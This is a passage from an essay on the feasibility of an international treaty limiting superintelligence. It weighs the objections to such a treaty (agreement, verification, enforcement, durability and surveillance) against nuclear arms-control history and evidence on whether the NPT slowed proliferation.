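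That would suit medical software or self-driving cars better than the most advanced AI. The 1944 convention that created ICAO covers only civil aircraft, so a similar agreement for AI would leave out military systems. Certification before sale also does nothing about a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Afina and Lewis think the ITU's regular revision of its rules would suit a fast-changing technology, but the conference that revises its radio regulations usually meets every three or four years, which is too slow for AI.

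Klyman and Piliero would limit what states do with AI rather than which AI systems they own. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for how American and Soviet ships behaved near each other without limiting the size of either navy. A similar agreement could require governments to give notice of large training runs or dangerous incidents. They also cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets through hacking, but within a few years American officials accused China of breaking it. Rules of conduct are easier to agree on than limits on technology, partly because each side keeps the means to break them.

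### Learning from a poor fit

Hatz replies in her review that critics overlook much of the comparison's purpose. Besides helping people avoid policies that failed, it gives them ideas for thinking about rivalry between armed powers and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

Ord's study in her review looks at how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He concludes that even an AI laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would have rivals close behind it, so leaving safety research until just before powerful AI arrives would be a mistake. Ding's study examines American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. The more complex the technology was, the more trust each side needed, because explaining it could reveal secrets. Rival AI laboratories can expect the same difficulty if they try to share safety methods. These lessons are useful even if no AI treaty ever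 resembles the NPT.

They don't make the NPT a suitable template, though, and Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires much closer similarity. The treaty's main promises relied on a weapon that everyone could recognise and on peaceful benefits that suppliers could usually share without also supplying a bomb. AI has no agreed equivalent of that weapon, and copying makes it harder to share AI's benefits without also sharing its dangerous capabilities.

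Control of supply is the part of the nuclear regime that transfers best to AI, and exporters developed much of it outside the treaty. People designing an AI agreement could learn more from the Nuclear Suppliers Group than from the NPT's articles. Chip-exporting countries could agree on common rules for sales and rentals, and revise them often as chips and training methods improve. Such rules could help the leading countries keep their lead, but they wouldn't keep a given level of AI from everyone else for decades, which is what the nuclear regime set out to do with the bomb.

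## The case that such regimes are fantastical

Critics who call an AI treaty a fantasy usually make at least one of five claims. States won't agree to it. If they do, they won't be able to check that others are complying. If they catch a state cheating, they won't enforce the treaty. If it works at first, they'll soon abandon it. And even if governments could make the treaty work, it would require more surveillance than free people should accept.

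A critic needs only one of the five claims to be right. The objection is also broader than the one about chips and uranium, because it would apply to almost any technology that the great powers badly want.

### What realists expect of treaties

The most general reason for doubt comes from realism, a school of thought that treats world politics as a contest for power among states. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state has some ability to attack others, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, that states want above all to survive, and that they think strategically about how to do so. In such a world, rules reflect the interests of the strongest states, which can abandon the rules when those interests change. Mearsheimer concludes that institutions have "minimal influence on state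 behavior".

Keohane and Martin (1995) replied that Mearsheimer's more specific forecasts had failed. He had expected the end of the Cold War to weaken both NATO and the European Community, but both were admitting new members. They thought he had then fallen back on a general claim that was equally false and harder to test.

Realism is more compatible with the NPT than it may seem. Mearsheimer accepts that states often cooperate, and his theory would roughly predict a treaty that protected the superpowers' lead over countries like West Germany. The theory counts much more strongly against a universal ban on superintelligence, which would require the strongest states to give up something they want for themselves.

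The strategist Colin Gray made a narrower argument in his 1992 book *House of Cards*. Bauer summarises it as the "arms control paradox", in which states can get arms control only when they don't need it. The United States doesn't need an arms treaty with Britain. It might need one with Russia or China, but the hostility that creates the need also prevents the agreement.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order while Russia and China want to replace it, so they have no shared idea of stability to write into a treaty. His main historical example is the 1972 treaty that restricted defences against ballistic missiles. American officials expected Moscow to build fewer missiles once it no longer had to overwhelm American defences. Instead, the largest Soviet build-up of weapons capable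 of destroying American forces came after the treaty.

The paradox is too simple, because enemies can want the same thing on a particular point. The superpowers were enemies when they agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963 and when they signed the NPT in 1968. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* also argues that restraint can improve relations, which makes further restraint easier. Trachtenberg's example shows that rivals may sign the same text for different reasons, and this could easily happen with AI. A government that signed a limit only to slow the leader would have little reason to keep to it after catching up.

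### Why states keep most of their promises

Critics of the realists can reply that governments keep most of the treaties they sign. By the 1990s, some scholars had concluded that states rarely break treaties on purpose and that punishment has little to do with their compliance. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states usually comply, but argue that this is because most treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway.

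They compare this to school orchestras that lost three-quarters of their rehearsals but still make about as few mistakes as orchestras in a district that kept its music funding. The orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music, so their few mistakes don't show that the lost rehearsals were useless.

Downs and his co-authors define a treaty's depth as the gap between what it requires and what states would have done without it. In their worked example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. The only restraint is the threat that the other country will raise its tariffs again for some number of periods. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A cut of 5 percent holds if the punishment would last two periods,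 but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Both countries would be better off with a deeper cut, but neither could rely on the other to stick to it.

Much of the history of arms control fits this pattern. The American–Soviet SALT agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers at about the existing level and allowed more missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the total number of weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Treaties around the end of the Cold War made real cuts, but Downs and colleagues suspect that the cuts look deeper than they were because the Soviet system was collapsing. Trade agreements did become more demanding, but governments also made retaliation against cheats quicker and more automatic.

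The MIRI draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty as an encouraging precedent. Downs and colleagues consider it the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most cheating. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons, though the limit was 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser Atago was 20 percent larger than announced. They also cite the battleship Yamato, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed. Cheating reduced the treaty's value but didn't eliminate it, since the treaty did get the naval powers to scrap large warships.

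The NPT required little of most of its members, which had no bomb programme to give up. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence that the United States and China would comply with a ban on superintelligence, which would require them to give up far more. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026, and a ban would make much of that spending pointless.

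Downs and colleagues argue that deep treaties need stronger enforcement, not that they are impossible. In their model, the threat of punishment in later periods deters cheating. AI makes enforcement harder because this threat wouldn't deter a government that expected a secret superintelligence to protect it from punishment, so other governments would have to stop it before it finished. If leaders instead believe that superintelligence would kill whoever built it, they gain nothing by cheating, and even a very deep treaty becomes fairly easy to keep.

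The theory also suggests which AI agreements are most likely. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers one in which the United States and China would notify each other of large training runs but could still proceed with them. This would be far easier to keep than a ban but would achieve much less.

### Will the powers agree?

Chatham House thinks the United States and China are deadlocked. Washington has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and it currently prefers not to regulate them at all. Beijing can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Smaller powers mostly want access to the technology, so they don't press for strict rules. Chatham House therefore calls enforceable agreements "politically untenable for both countries at present".

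McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that people within one country can't agree on what a safe or "aligned" model would be, let alone countries with different political systems. They point out that China wouldn't sign even a non-binding text on the responsible military use of AI. This is a good argument against treaties that try to write shared values into AI. It has much less force against a cap on training compute, since governments that disagree about free speech can still agree on a maximum number of operations.

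A stronger argument against a ban is that many people in government now think somebody will win the AI race, and they will act on that belief even if it's wrong. American and Soviet leaders, by contrast, both expected to lose a nuclear war. Yudkowsky's case for a treaty requires leaders to believe that the winner of the AI race would die too, but scientists disagree publicly about this. Most governments have cut emissions less than they said they would, even with a scientific consensus on climate change. With superintelligence, there might be no conclusive evidence of the danger until the disaster happens.

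A smaller disaster might change minds sooner, and Chatham House expects lasting AI governance to come only after a crisis. But according to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, it isn't obvious that scares like Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that Soviet officials feared was cover for a real attack, made governments much more open to arms control. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a better precedent, since the superpowers set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests within a year. The public had followed that crisis as it happened but knew little about Able Archer at the time. An AI accident that a company or government could hide, or blame on a careless operator, would probably have less effect.

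### Can anyone check without spying?

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspection is usually the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to be open enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but what inspectors learn must not give their own government too much of a military advantage. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and then no deal is possible even if both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

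They find this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military build-up over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how weak its forces were, while France would not trust Germany without inspections. Limits on the largest warships worked better because spies could count the ships from outside. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

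Daley gives an example from early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven. Scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government chose its number by deciding how much doubt it could accept, not by scientific calculation. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

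The same conflict would arise at data centres, because one building may house commercial work, military projects and intelligence files. To inspect Chinese sites, the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into its own. McBride and Thierer think that monitors would need deep access to models, data and code, and that governments and companies are very unlikely to allow it. Daley adds that better AI tools may not help, since a tool that is good at spotting a forbidden training run in a data centre's records will also be good at extracting secrets from them.

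This makes checking difficult, but not impossible. Coe and Vaynman found that the superpowers accepted inspections in the few cases where they thought the risk of exposure was fairly small. The feasibility of an AI treaty therefore depends partly on whether engineers can find ways to confirm what chips are doing without revealing much else.

### The promise to Ukraine

Critics who doubt that anyone would enforce an AI treaty often cite the Budapest Memorandum. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited a large number of nuclear warheads, though Moscow still controlled the launch codes. Ukraine joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state in December 1994 and had sent the last warheads to Russia by mid-1996. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale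 invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and supplied weapons, but they did not send troops to fight.

The critics conclude from the Budapest Memorandum that powerful countries ignore their written promises whenever it suits them, but the memorandum was a very weak agreement. American negotiators offered "assurances" rather than "guarantees" because a guarantee might have obliged the United States to fight. The memorandum has no inspections or penalties. Its signatories promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, only if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Its failure is strong evidence against relying on promises alone, but it doesn't show that a treaty with real penalties would fail.

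Two of its lessons do apply to AI. First, nuclear-armed states can break promises without much fear of a military response, and the United States and China, which matter most for an AI treaty, are both nuclear-armed. Second, Ukraine could not take back the nuclear weapons it gave up under the agreement. Any country asked to dismantle its data centres will remember that, and will want a stronger guarantee than a signed promise in return.

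Governments are also slow to admit that a treaty partner is cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that Washington tends to care more about preserving an agreement than about whether the other side is complying. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, but stayed in the treaty for another five years. A response that slow would come too late under an AI treaty if a cheat needed only months to train a forbidden model.

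### How long would it last?

Even agreements that work for a while often end when politics change. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, in 2020. Russia left the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 2023. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences blames domestic politics that punish compromise, new technologies, and rivalries among more than two powers. All of these would affect an AI treaty. The Biden administration's rule on exports of AI chips and model weights lasted four months, whereas the MIRI draft might have to last for decades.

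A complete ban also makes cheating more rewarding as other states comply. The last American–Russian arms treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. A secret extra 500 would hardly have changed the balance, but in a world with no nuclear weapons, a country with 500 could threaten everyone else. Similarly, if several states had very advanced AI, one more system might not matter much, but the only country to break a worldwide halt could get far ahead.

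Profit makes this temptation worse. Hardly anyone gets rich by building a nuclear weapon, so few companies lobby for the right to do it. Advanced AI is more like illegal drugs, which governments can't even keep out of prisons, because so many people want it that suppliers will take large risks. But a large data centre needs as much power as a city and is much harder to hide than a packet of drugs, so the comparison will only hold if training gets much cheaper.

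Some agreements have lasted, including the NPT, in force since 1970, and the Antarctic Treaty, in force since 1961. Most of their members have never had much to gain by leaving, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

### The price in surveillance

OpenAI worried in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something close to a global surveillance regime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described how such a regime might work if a technology let ordinary people cause mass destruction. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output, at $140 a person each year.

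Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He argues that if a technology let any of millions of people destroy a city or worse, a state would have to stop every one of them, which it could do only by watching everyone. He warns that the same system could protect a dictatorship from revolt, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, people might never be able to replace it.

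Critics of AI treaties can use this to argue that a ban won't work without such surveillance, and that a ban with it might be as bad as the danger. But Bostrom considers technologies that only a few powerful states can use separately. For these, he thinks the main need is for governments to restrain one another, and it is less clear that watching ordinary citizens would help.

Superintelligence is closer to this second problem as long as training it takes thousands of advanced chips. Officials would have to watch chip factories, data centres and power lines, which would intrude on a few companies but hardly affect anyone else. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 14 in six years. That is below the 16 chips that the MIRI draft would let people own without registering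 them.

The draft limits research to prevent this, but officials would then have to watch researchers as well as chips. The surveillance objection is therefore fairly weak against a ban that lasts a few years and strong against one that lasts for generations. Supporters of a ban should say how long they need it to last, and what they would do if it ended before anyone had learned to build superintelligence safely.

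### What "infeasible" means

People who call a treaty infeasible may mean that it's impossible, that it's unlikely, or that current governments don't want it. A treaty would be impossible if, say, no method could ever detect forbidden training. Most of the evidence in this debate supports a weaker claim. When Chatham House says that enforceable agreements are untenable "at present", it is describing what two governments want, which could change after an election or an accident.

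An analyst can reasonably report that the American president won't sign an AI treaty, but the president can't use that refusal as a reason for refusing. McBride and Thierer sometimes blur this distinction. They argue that an AI treaty can't work, but also that the United States would be foolish to accept binding limits because rivals would use them to catch up. The second argument is about whether a treaty is desirable, and it would still apply if everyone else were willing to sign. Their claim that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" is also too sweeping, since the Soviet Union helped create the NPT, though the secret Soviet bioweapons programme shows why they worry.

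What is politically possible can change quickly. Hatz describes a study by Zaidi and Dafoe of the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led to serious diplomacy over proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control. In 1946 an official American report proposed that an international body should own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities, and the United States presented a version of this proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations.

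It failed, and Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing hostility between the superpowers, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. This history supports both sides. It shows that governments can go from ignoring an idea to negotiating over it within a couple of years, but also that they stopped at the point where they would have had to give up control. The agreement the superpowers reached 22 years later let them keep their weapons.

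Critics should also explain what they would do instead. McBride and Thierer want the United States to stay ahead of its rivals. This plan has its own feasibility problem, because the American lead in models is only months and the United States would have to keep it indefinitely. The plan also assumes that the leader can control what it builds. Anyone who demands proof that a treaty would work should demand the same proof for this plan. Critics who think superintelligence is a distant or imaginary danger can more easily answer that nothing drastic is needed, but then the disagreement is about the danger, not about treaties.

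### Long odds and high stakes

Supporters of a ban sometimes reply that even a small chance of success is worth pursuing when everyone's life is at stake. Suppose a campaign for a worldwide treaty has a 2 percent chance of succeeding, and success would cut the risk of human extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent. The campaign then reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point on average. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 8.2 million lives, which would make the campaign worthwhile even though it will probably fail.

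But the calculation assumes that failure does no harm. If a failed campaign, which is the outcome in 98 percent of cases, raised the risk by just a tenth of a percentage point, perhaps because careful developers had slowed down and reckless ones had not, nearly the whole benefit would disappear. Nobody can estimate such small effects reliably. Campaigners could also have used the same money and political attention for something else, such as research into controlling AI or a more modest agreement. With stakes this high, a proposal can be worth pursuing despite low odds, but not if it could make things worse or if something else would do more good.

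A treaty needs states to agree, check, enforce and persist. These steps are linked, because leaders frightened enough of superintelligence to sign a deep treaty would also be more willing to admit inspectors and punish cheats. Treating the steps as independent therefore underestimates the chance of success. If each had an even chance, the chance of all four would be only about 6 percent if they were independent. If they all depended on whether leaders became that frightened, and this had an even chance of happening, the chance of success could be close to 50 percent. The five claims seem decisive together partly because each assumes that governments will go on wanting what they want now.

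Negotiations for an ambitious treaty may produce a smaller one. In 1963 the superpowers failed to agree on a complete nuclear test ban, but they did agree to stop testing in the atmosphere, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout. Those who want an agreement to limit the spread of AI, or to require advance notice of large training runs, can count such a result as progress. A partial treaty is much less useful to those who think that a single superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone, because they think it could only delay that outcome.

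## Did the treaty slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than American officials feared in the early 1960s. The NPT explains less of the difference than advocates of an AI treaty often claim, because the officials' forecasts were unsound and other factors also kept the number down.

### What the forecasters expected

Kennedy gave his famous warning about the spread of nuclear weapons while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, not for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 21 March 1963 he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that, unless the test ban talks succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). By 1975 there were seven, counting Israel, which has never admitted having the bomb, and India, which had tested one device and called it peaceful. But Kennedy was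 describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and he was trying to win support for a treaty that the Senate would have to approve.

The secret study behind his remarks, by his defence secretary Robert McNamara, was less alarming than it sounded, because it mostly estimated which countries were able to build a bomb rather than which were likely to. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) reproduces the study's table of candidates. The table covers fifteen countries, not counting three Soviet allies and France, which had already tested a bomb. McNamara rated the motivation of ten of the fifteen as low or very low.

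That June, American intelligence agencies made the same distinction in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). They listed eight more countries that could have working nuclear weapons within ten years, but believed that only China had started a programme. Censors cut the countries' names from an earlier release, and Lavoy presumed that the list matched McNamara's eight. A fuller version released in 2026 lists Canada and Italy instead of McNamara's Australia and South Africa.

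The cost wouldn't have stopped most of these countries. The agencies estimated that a minimal programme would cost $140–180 million up to the first test, or very roughly $1.5–2 billion in today's money. They expected political and military considerations to matter more than wealth or skill.

| Country on the 1963 list | Estimated time from decision to first test | US treaty ally in 1963? | What happened |
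|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | Yes | Joined the NPT in 1969, no bomb |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | No | Joined in 1970, no bomb |
| Israel | 2–3 years | No | Built a bomb by about 1967, never joined |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | Yes | Joined in 1975, no bomb |
| India | 4–5 years | No | Tested in 1974, never joined |
| Italy | 5–6 years | Yes | Joined in 1975, no bomb |
| Japan | 5–6 years | Yes | Joined in 1976, no bomb |
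| China | Test possible in 1964 | No | Tested in 1964, joined in 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state |

American alliances explain which of these eight countries built nuclear weapons almost as well as the NPT does. All five that joined the treaty as non-nuclear states kept their promise not to build them, and the three that built them did so outside the treaty. But four of the five that joined were also American allies, and none of the three that built bombs was, so Sweden is the only case that alliances don't explain.

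The forecasters also worried about the wrong countries. In 1957 the State Department's intelligence bureau rightly expected French and Chinese programmes, but it also predicted Swedish and West German bombs within ten years, according to a collection of its reports at the Wilson Center. Neither list of eight in 1963 included Pakistan or North Korea. After India's test in 1974, the CIA thought ten more countries had the potential and incentive to follow, as Robichaud recounts in Asterisk, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. The NPT had been in force for four years by then, so the analysts evidently didn't expect it to achieve much.

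These mistakes make the forecasts a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. Lavoy reports that by 1985 American analysts had concluded that the incentives to build a bomb had never been as strong as they had once thought.

### Who joins a treaty

Suppose that 90 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and ten want them. The 90 sign a treaty because they give up nothing by signing, the ten refuse, and five of the ten build a bomb. Half of the refusers and none of the signatories now have nuclear weapons, yet the treaty hasn't changed what any country did.

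This selection problem affects every comparison between members and non-members of the NPT. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes countries that never wanted the bomb from countries that wanted it but joined under pressure and were then constrained. A country may also join under one government and regret it under the next. The Shah's government ratified the treaty for Iran in 1970, for example, and the Islamic Republic inherited the commitment. Researchers can't reliably tell these groups apart, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it.

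Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Of the 13 earlier statistical studies they reviewed, six had linked the treaty with less proliferation, while seven had found mixed results or no significant link. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that looked similar in their model. In this matched sample, a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member.

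The nearly sixfold difference is the best statistical evidence in the treaty's favour. Fuhrmann and Lupu also calculated that an unmeasured factor would need a large influence to reverse the result. But they couldn't directly measure how much each government wanted the bomb, which could easily have a large influence. CSIS concludes that statistics may never settle the question, because nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random or rerun history without it.

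Even if the estimate is right, it measures the effect of membership as a whole, not just of the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. A country that joined in 1980 also admitted inspectors and knew that, if it was caught cheating, suppliers might cut it off and Washington might punish it. Comparing members with non-members doesn't separate the effect of the promise from the effects of inspections and possible punishment.

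The data are also thin. Only a few countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and because weapons programmes are secret, scholars disagree about when many of them began and ended. According to CSIS, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in a 2011 review that small changes in how researchers classify events can alter a study's conclusions.

Sagan had argued in an earlier article, *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), that the reasons vary. Some governments want the bomb because they fear a rival. In other countries, scientists, officers or politicians promote it because it helps them at home, and some leaders want it as a sign of great-power status. India held its first test ten years after China's, which is odd if fear of China was the main reason. Sagan thought that Indira Gandhi's need for domestic support explained the timing better.

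How much a treaty can do depends mainly on why a government wants the bomb. If it is worried that its neighbours might build one, their promises and inspections can reassure it. But a treaty has little to offer a government whose enemy already has the bomb. A treaty can also help opponents of the bomb within a country. In 1963 the American agencies predicted that an agreement would "reinforce internal opposition where it already existed", and that it would inhibit even some countries that didn't sign.

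### Sanctions and protection

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions did much to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. He analysed countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a data set of American sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. He considers the poor reputation of sanctions misleading because it is based on how rarely they stopped programmes already under way, and the countries with the most to lose from sanctions never started one. After Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s, only isolated, inward-looking governments kept trying to get nuclear weapons, and sanctions had little effect on them.

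The timing supports him. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so afterwards, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a profile Brown University published when Miller joined its faculty. That is a fall from about one new programme every two years to one every fifteen or more. The NPT entered into force midway through the busier period, and Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq all began seeking a bomb after that. Still, the treaty's membership grew throughout the 1970s, so it may have taken a while to work.

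American pressure helped curb the weapons programmes of both South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops from the country. Under American and Canadian pressure, it ratified the NPT in 1975 and early the next year gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. Treaty membership alone didn't restrain Taiwan, which had ratified in 1970 but kept working towards a bomb until American officials intervened, first in the late 1970s and again in 1988.

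These two cases seem to contradict the finding that sanctions don't stop existing programmes. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) explains that a credible threat can halt a programme if the country depends on the United States and underestimated the risk of sanctions when it started the programme. He also concludes that the fear of sanctions largely explains the decline in proliferation.

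That conclusion may overstate the effect of sanctions. Countries that depend on the United States for trade often have its military protection too, so they have less need for nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell whether South Korea was more afraid of losing American money or American troops.

Robichaud puts more weight on security guarantees. After India's test, he writes, the United States renewed its guarantees to allies that did without the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed any nuclear ambitions in its own alliance. In 1963, American analysts had expected West Germany to stick to peaceful nuclear work, but thought its interest in a bomb would grow if it began to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend it.

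The Soviet Union controlled its allies more simply, by forbidding them nuclear weapons. McNamara's table, from five years before anyone signed the NPT, lists East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland as "USSR prohibits". Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked both the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and both refused. Egypt abandoned the idea after losing the 1967 war and signed the treaty the following year, hoping that Israel would too.

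The superpowers didn't always put non-proliferation first. When American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test, Moscow rejected the idea of a joint operation. American intelligence analysts warned in a 1966 estimate that proliferation could get worse because both superpowers might be unwilling to put preventing it ahead of their other aims. In the 1980s, Washington wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, so it waived sanctions while Pakistan worked on a bomb.

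Robichaud thinks a shared belief that states shouldn't acquire nuclear weapons may matter more than any of these pressures. This explanation is the hardest to test, because a government that obeys the norm behaves just like one that never wanted a bomb. It is also the most favourable to the treaty, since nearly every country has expressed the norm by joining.

### South Africa, Libya and North Korea

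South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It was outside the treaty when it built them, so it broke no commitment under it. It began a crash programme in 1973, according to Lavoy, and eventually made six bombs. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon the test. The superpowers cooperated well, but the programme continued.

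South Africa's government ended its nuclear weapons program in 1989. By then Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was winding down, and South Africa's leaders wanted to end the isolation that apartheid had brought. The country joined the NPT in 1991 and in 1993 publicly admitted that it had once had nuclear bombs. The treaty didn't cause the decision to disarm, but it made disarmament easier to prove, because South Africa could join as an ordinary non-nuclear member and let the IAEA check that the weapons were gone.

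Libya ratified the treaty in 1975 but violated it for years, buying centrifuge parts and a weapon design from A.Q. Khan's network. Inspectors didn't detect the violations. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he was giving up the nuclear weapons programme, and American aircraft soon flew its most sensitive equipment out of the country.

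People still argue about why Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The United States had invaded Iraq that March, and in October Western intelligence had intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. But Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons as early as 1999, when it was trying to escape sanctions over the Lockerbie bombing, so fear of invasion can't be the whole explanation. The nuclear programme was also going badly. These reasons have little to do with the treaty, except that it had made the programme illegal. In 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed Gaddafi, and North Korea's government cited Libya as proof that it had been right to keep its own weapons.

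North Korea joined in December 1985, after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of selling it power reactors. It delayed full inspections until 1992. The IAEA then found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 the country announced that it was leaving, but it suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors.

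The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This count is generous, because North Korea produced some of its plutonium as a member and left before it tested.

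Still, inspections gave other governments 14 years' warning, far longer than anyone could count on with AI, and the freeze stopped plutonium production for eight of those years. Those governments had time to act but couldn't agree on anything that would change North Korea's mind. North Korea's isolation fits Miller's theory of who defies sanctions, but a review in H-Diplo/ISSF notes that Miller has also written about why most theories failed to account for the country's success.

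### The countries that stayed outside

The treaty was unlikely to stop India, Israel and Pakistan, because countries were free to refuse it and these three had stronger reasons to want a bomb than most members did. Israel had fought its neighbours repeatedly, India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and Pakistan lost half its population when India helped Bangladesh become independent in 1971. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who led Pakistan after that defeat, had said its people would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary to get a bomb.

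The treaty may have made India and Israel more discreet, though neither signed it. India waited 24 years after its first test before holding another, and Israel has never openly tested or declared a weapon. This gives some support to the 1963 prediction that an agreement would inhibit non-signatories, but both countries had other reasons to be careful, including a wish to avoid trouble with the United States.

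Argentina and Brazil also stayed out of the treaty, and for years each suspected the other of seeking a bomb. After civilian governments replaced their military rulers in the 1980s, the two countries began visiting each other's nuclear plants, and in 1991 they created a joint inspection agency. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after the rivalry had ended. Before joining, they had relied on safeguards and promises much like the treaty's.

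### The record in 2026

Membership has reached 191 states, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), but the members increasingly fail to agree. At the review conference that ended on 22 May, the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut a 13-page draft to eight pages and still decided not to put it forward. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure largely to a line saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the line, but Iran refused to accept it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

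The 2015 conference failed over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed, though he thinks the third came remarkably close to agreement.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the five recognised nuclear powers and the war with Iran. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The deleted passages included a call for a new American–Russian arms treaty and a passage on promising not to use nuclear weapons first. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) finds that stated support for the treaty is still strong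 but that little action follows from it.

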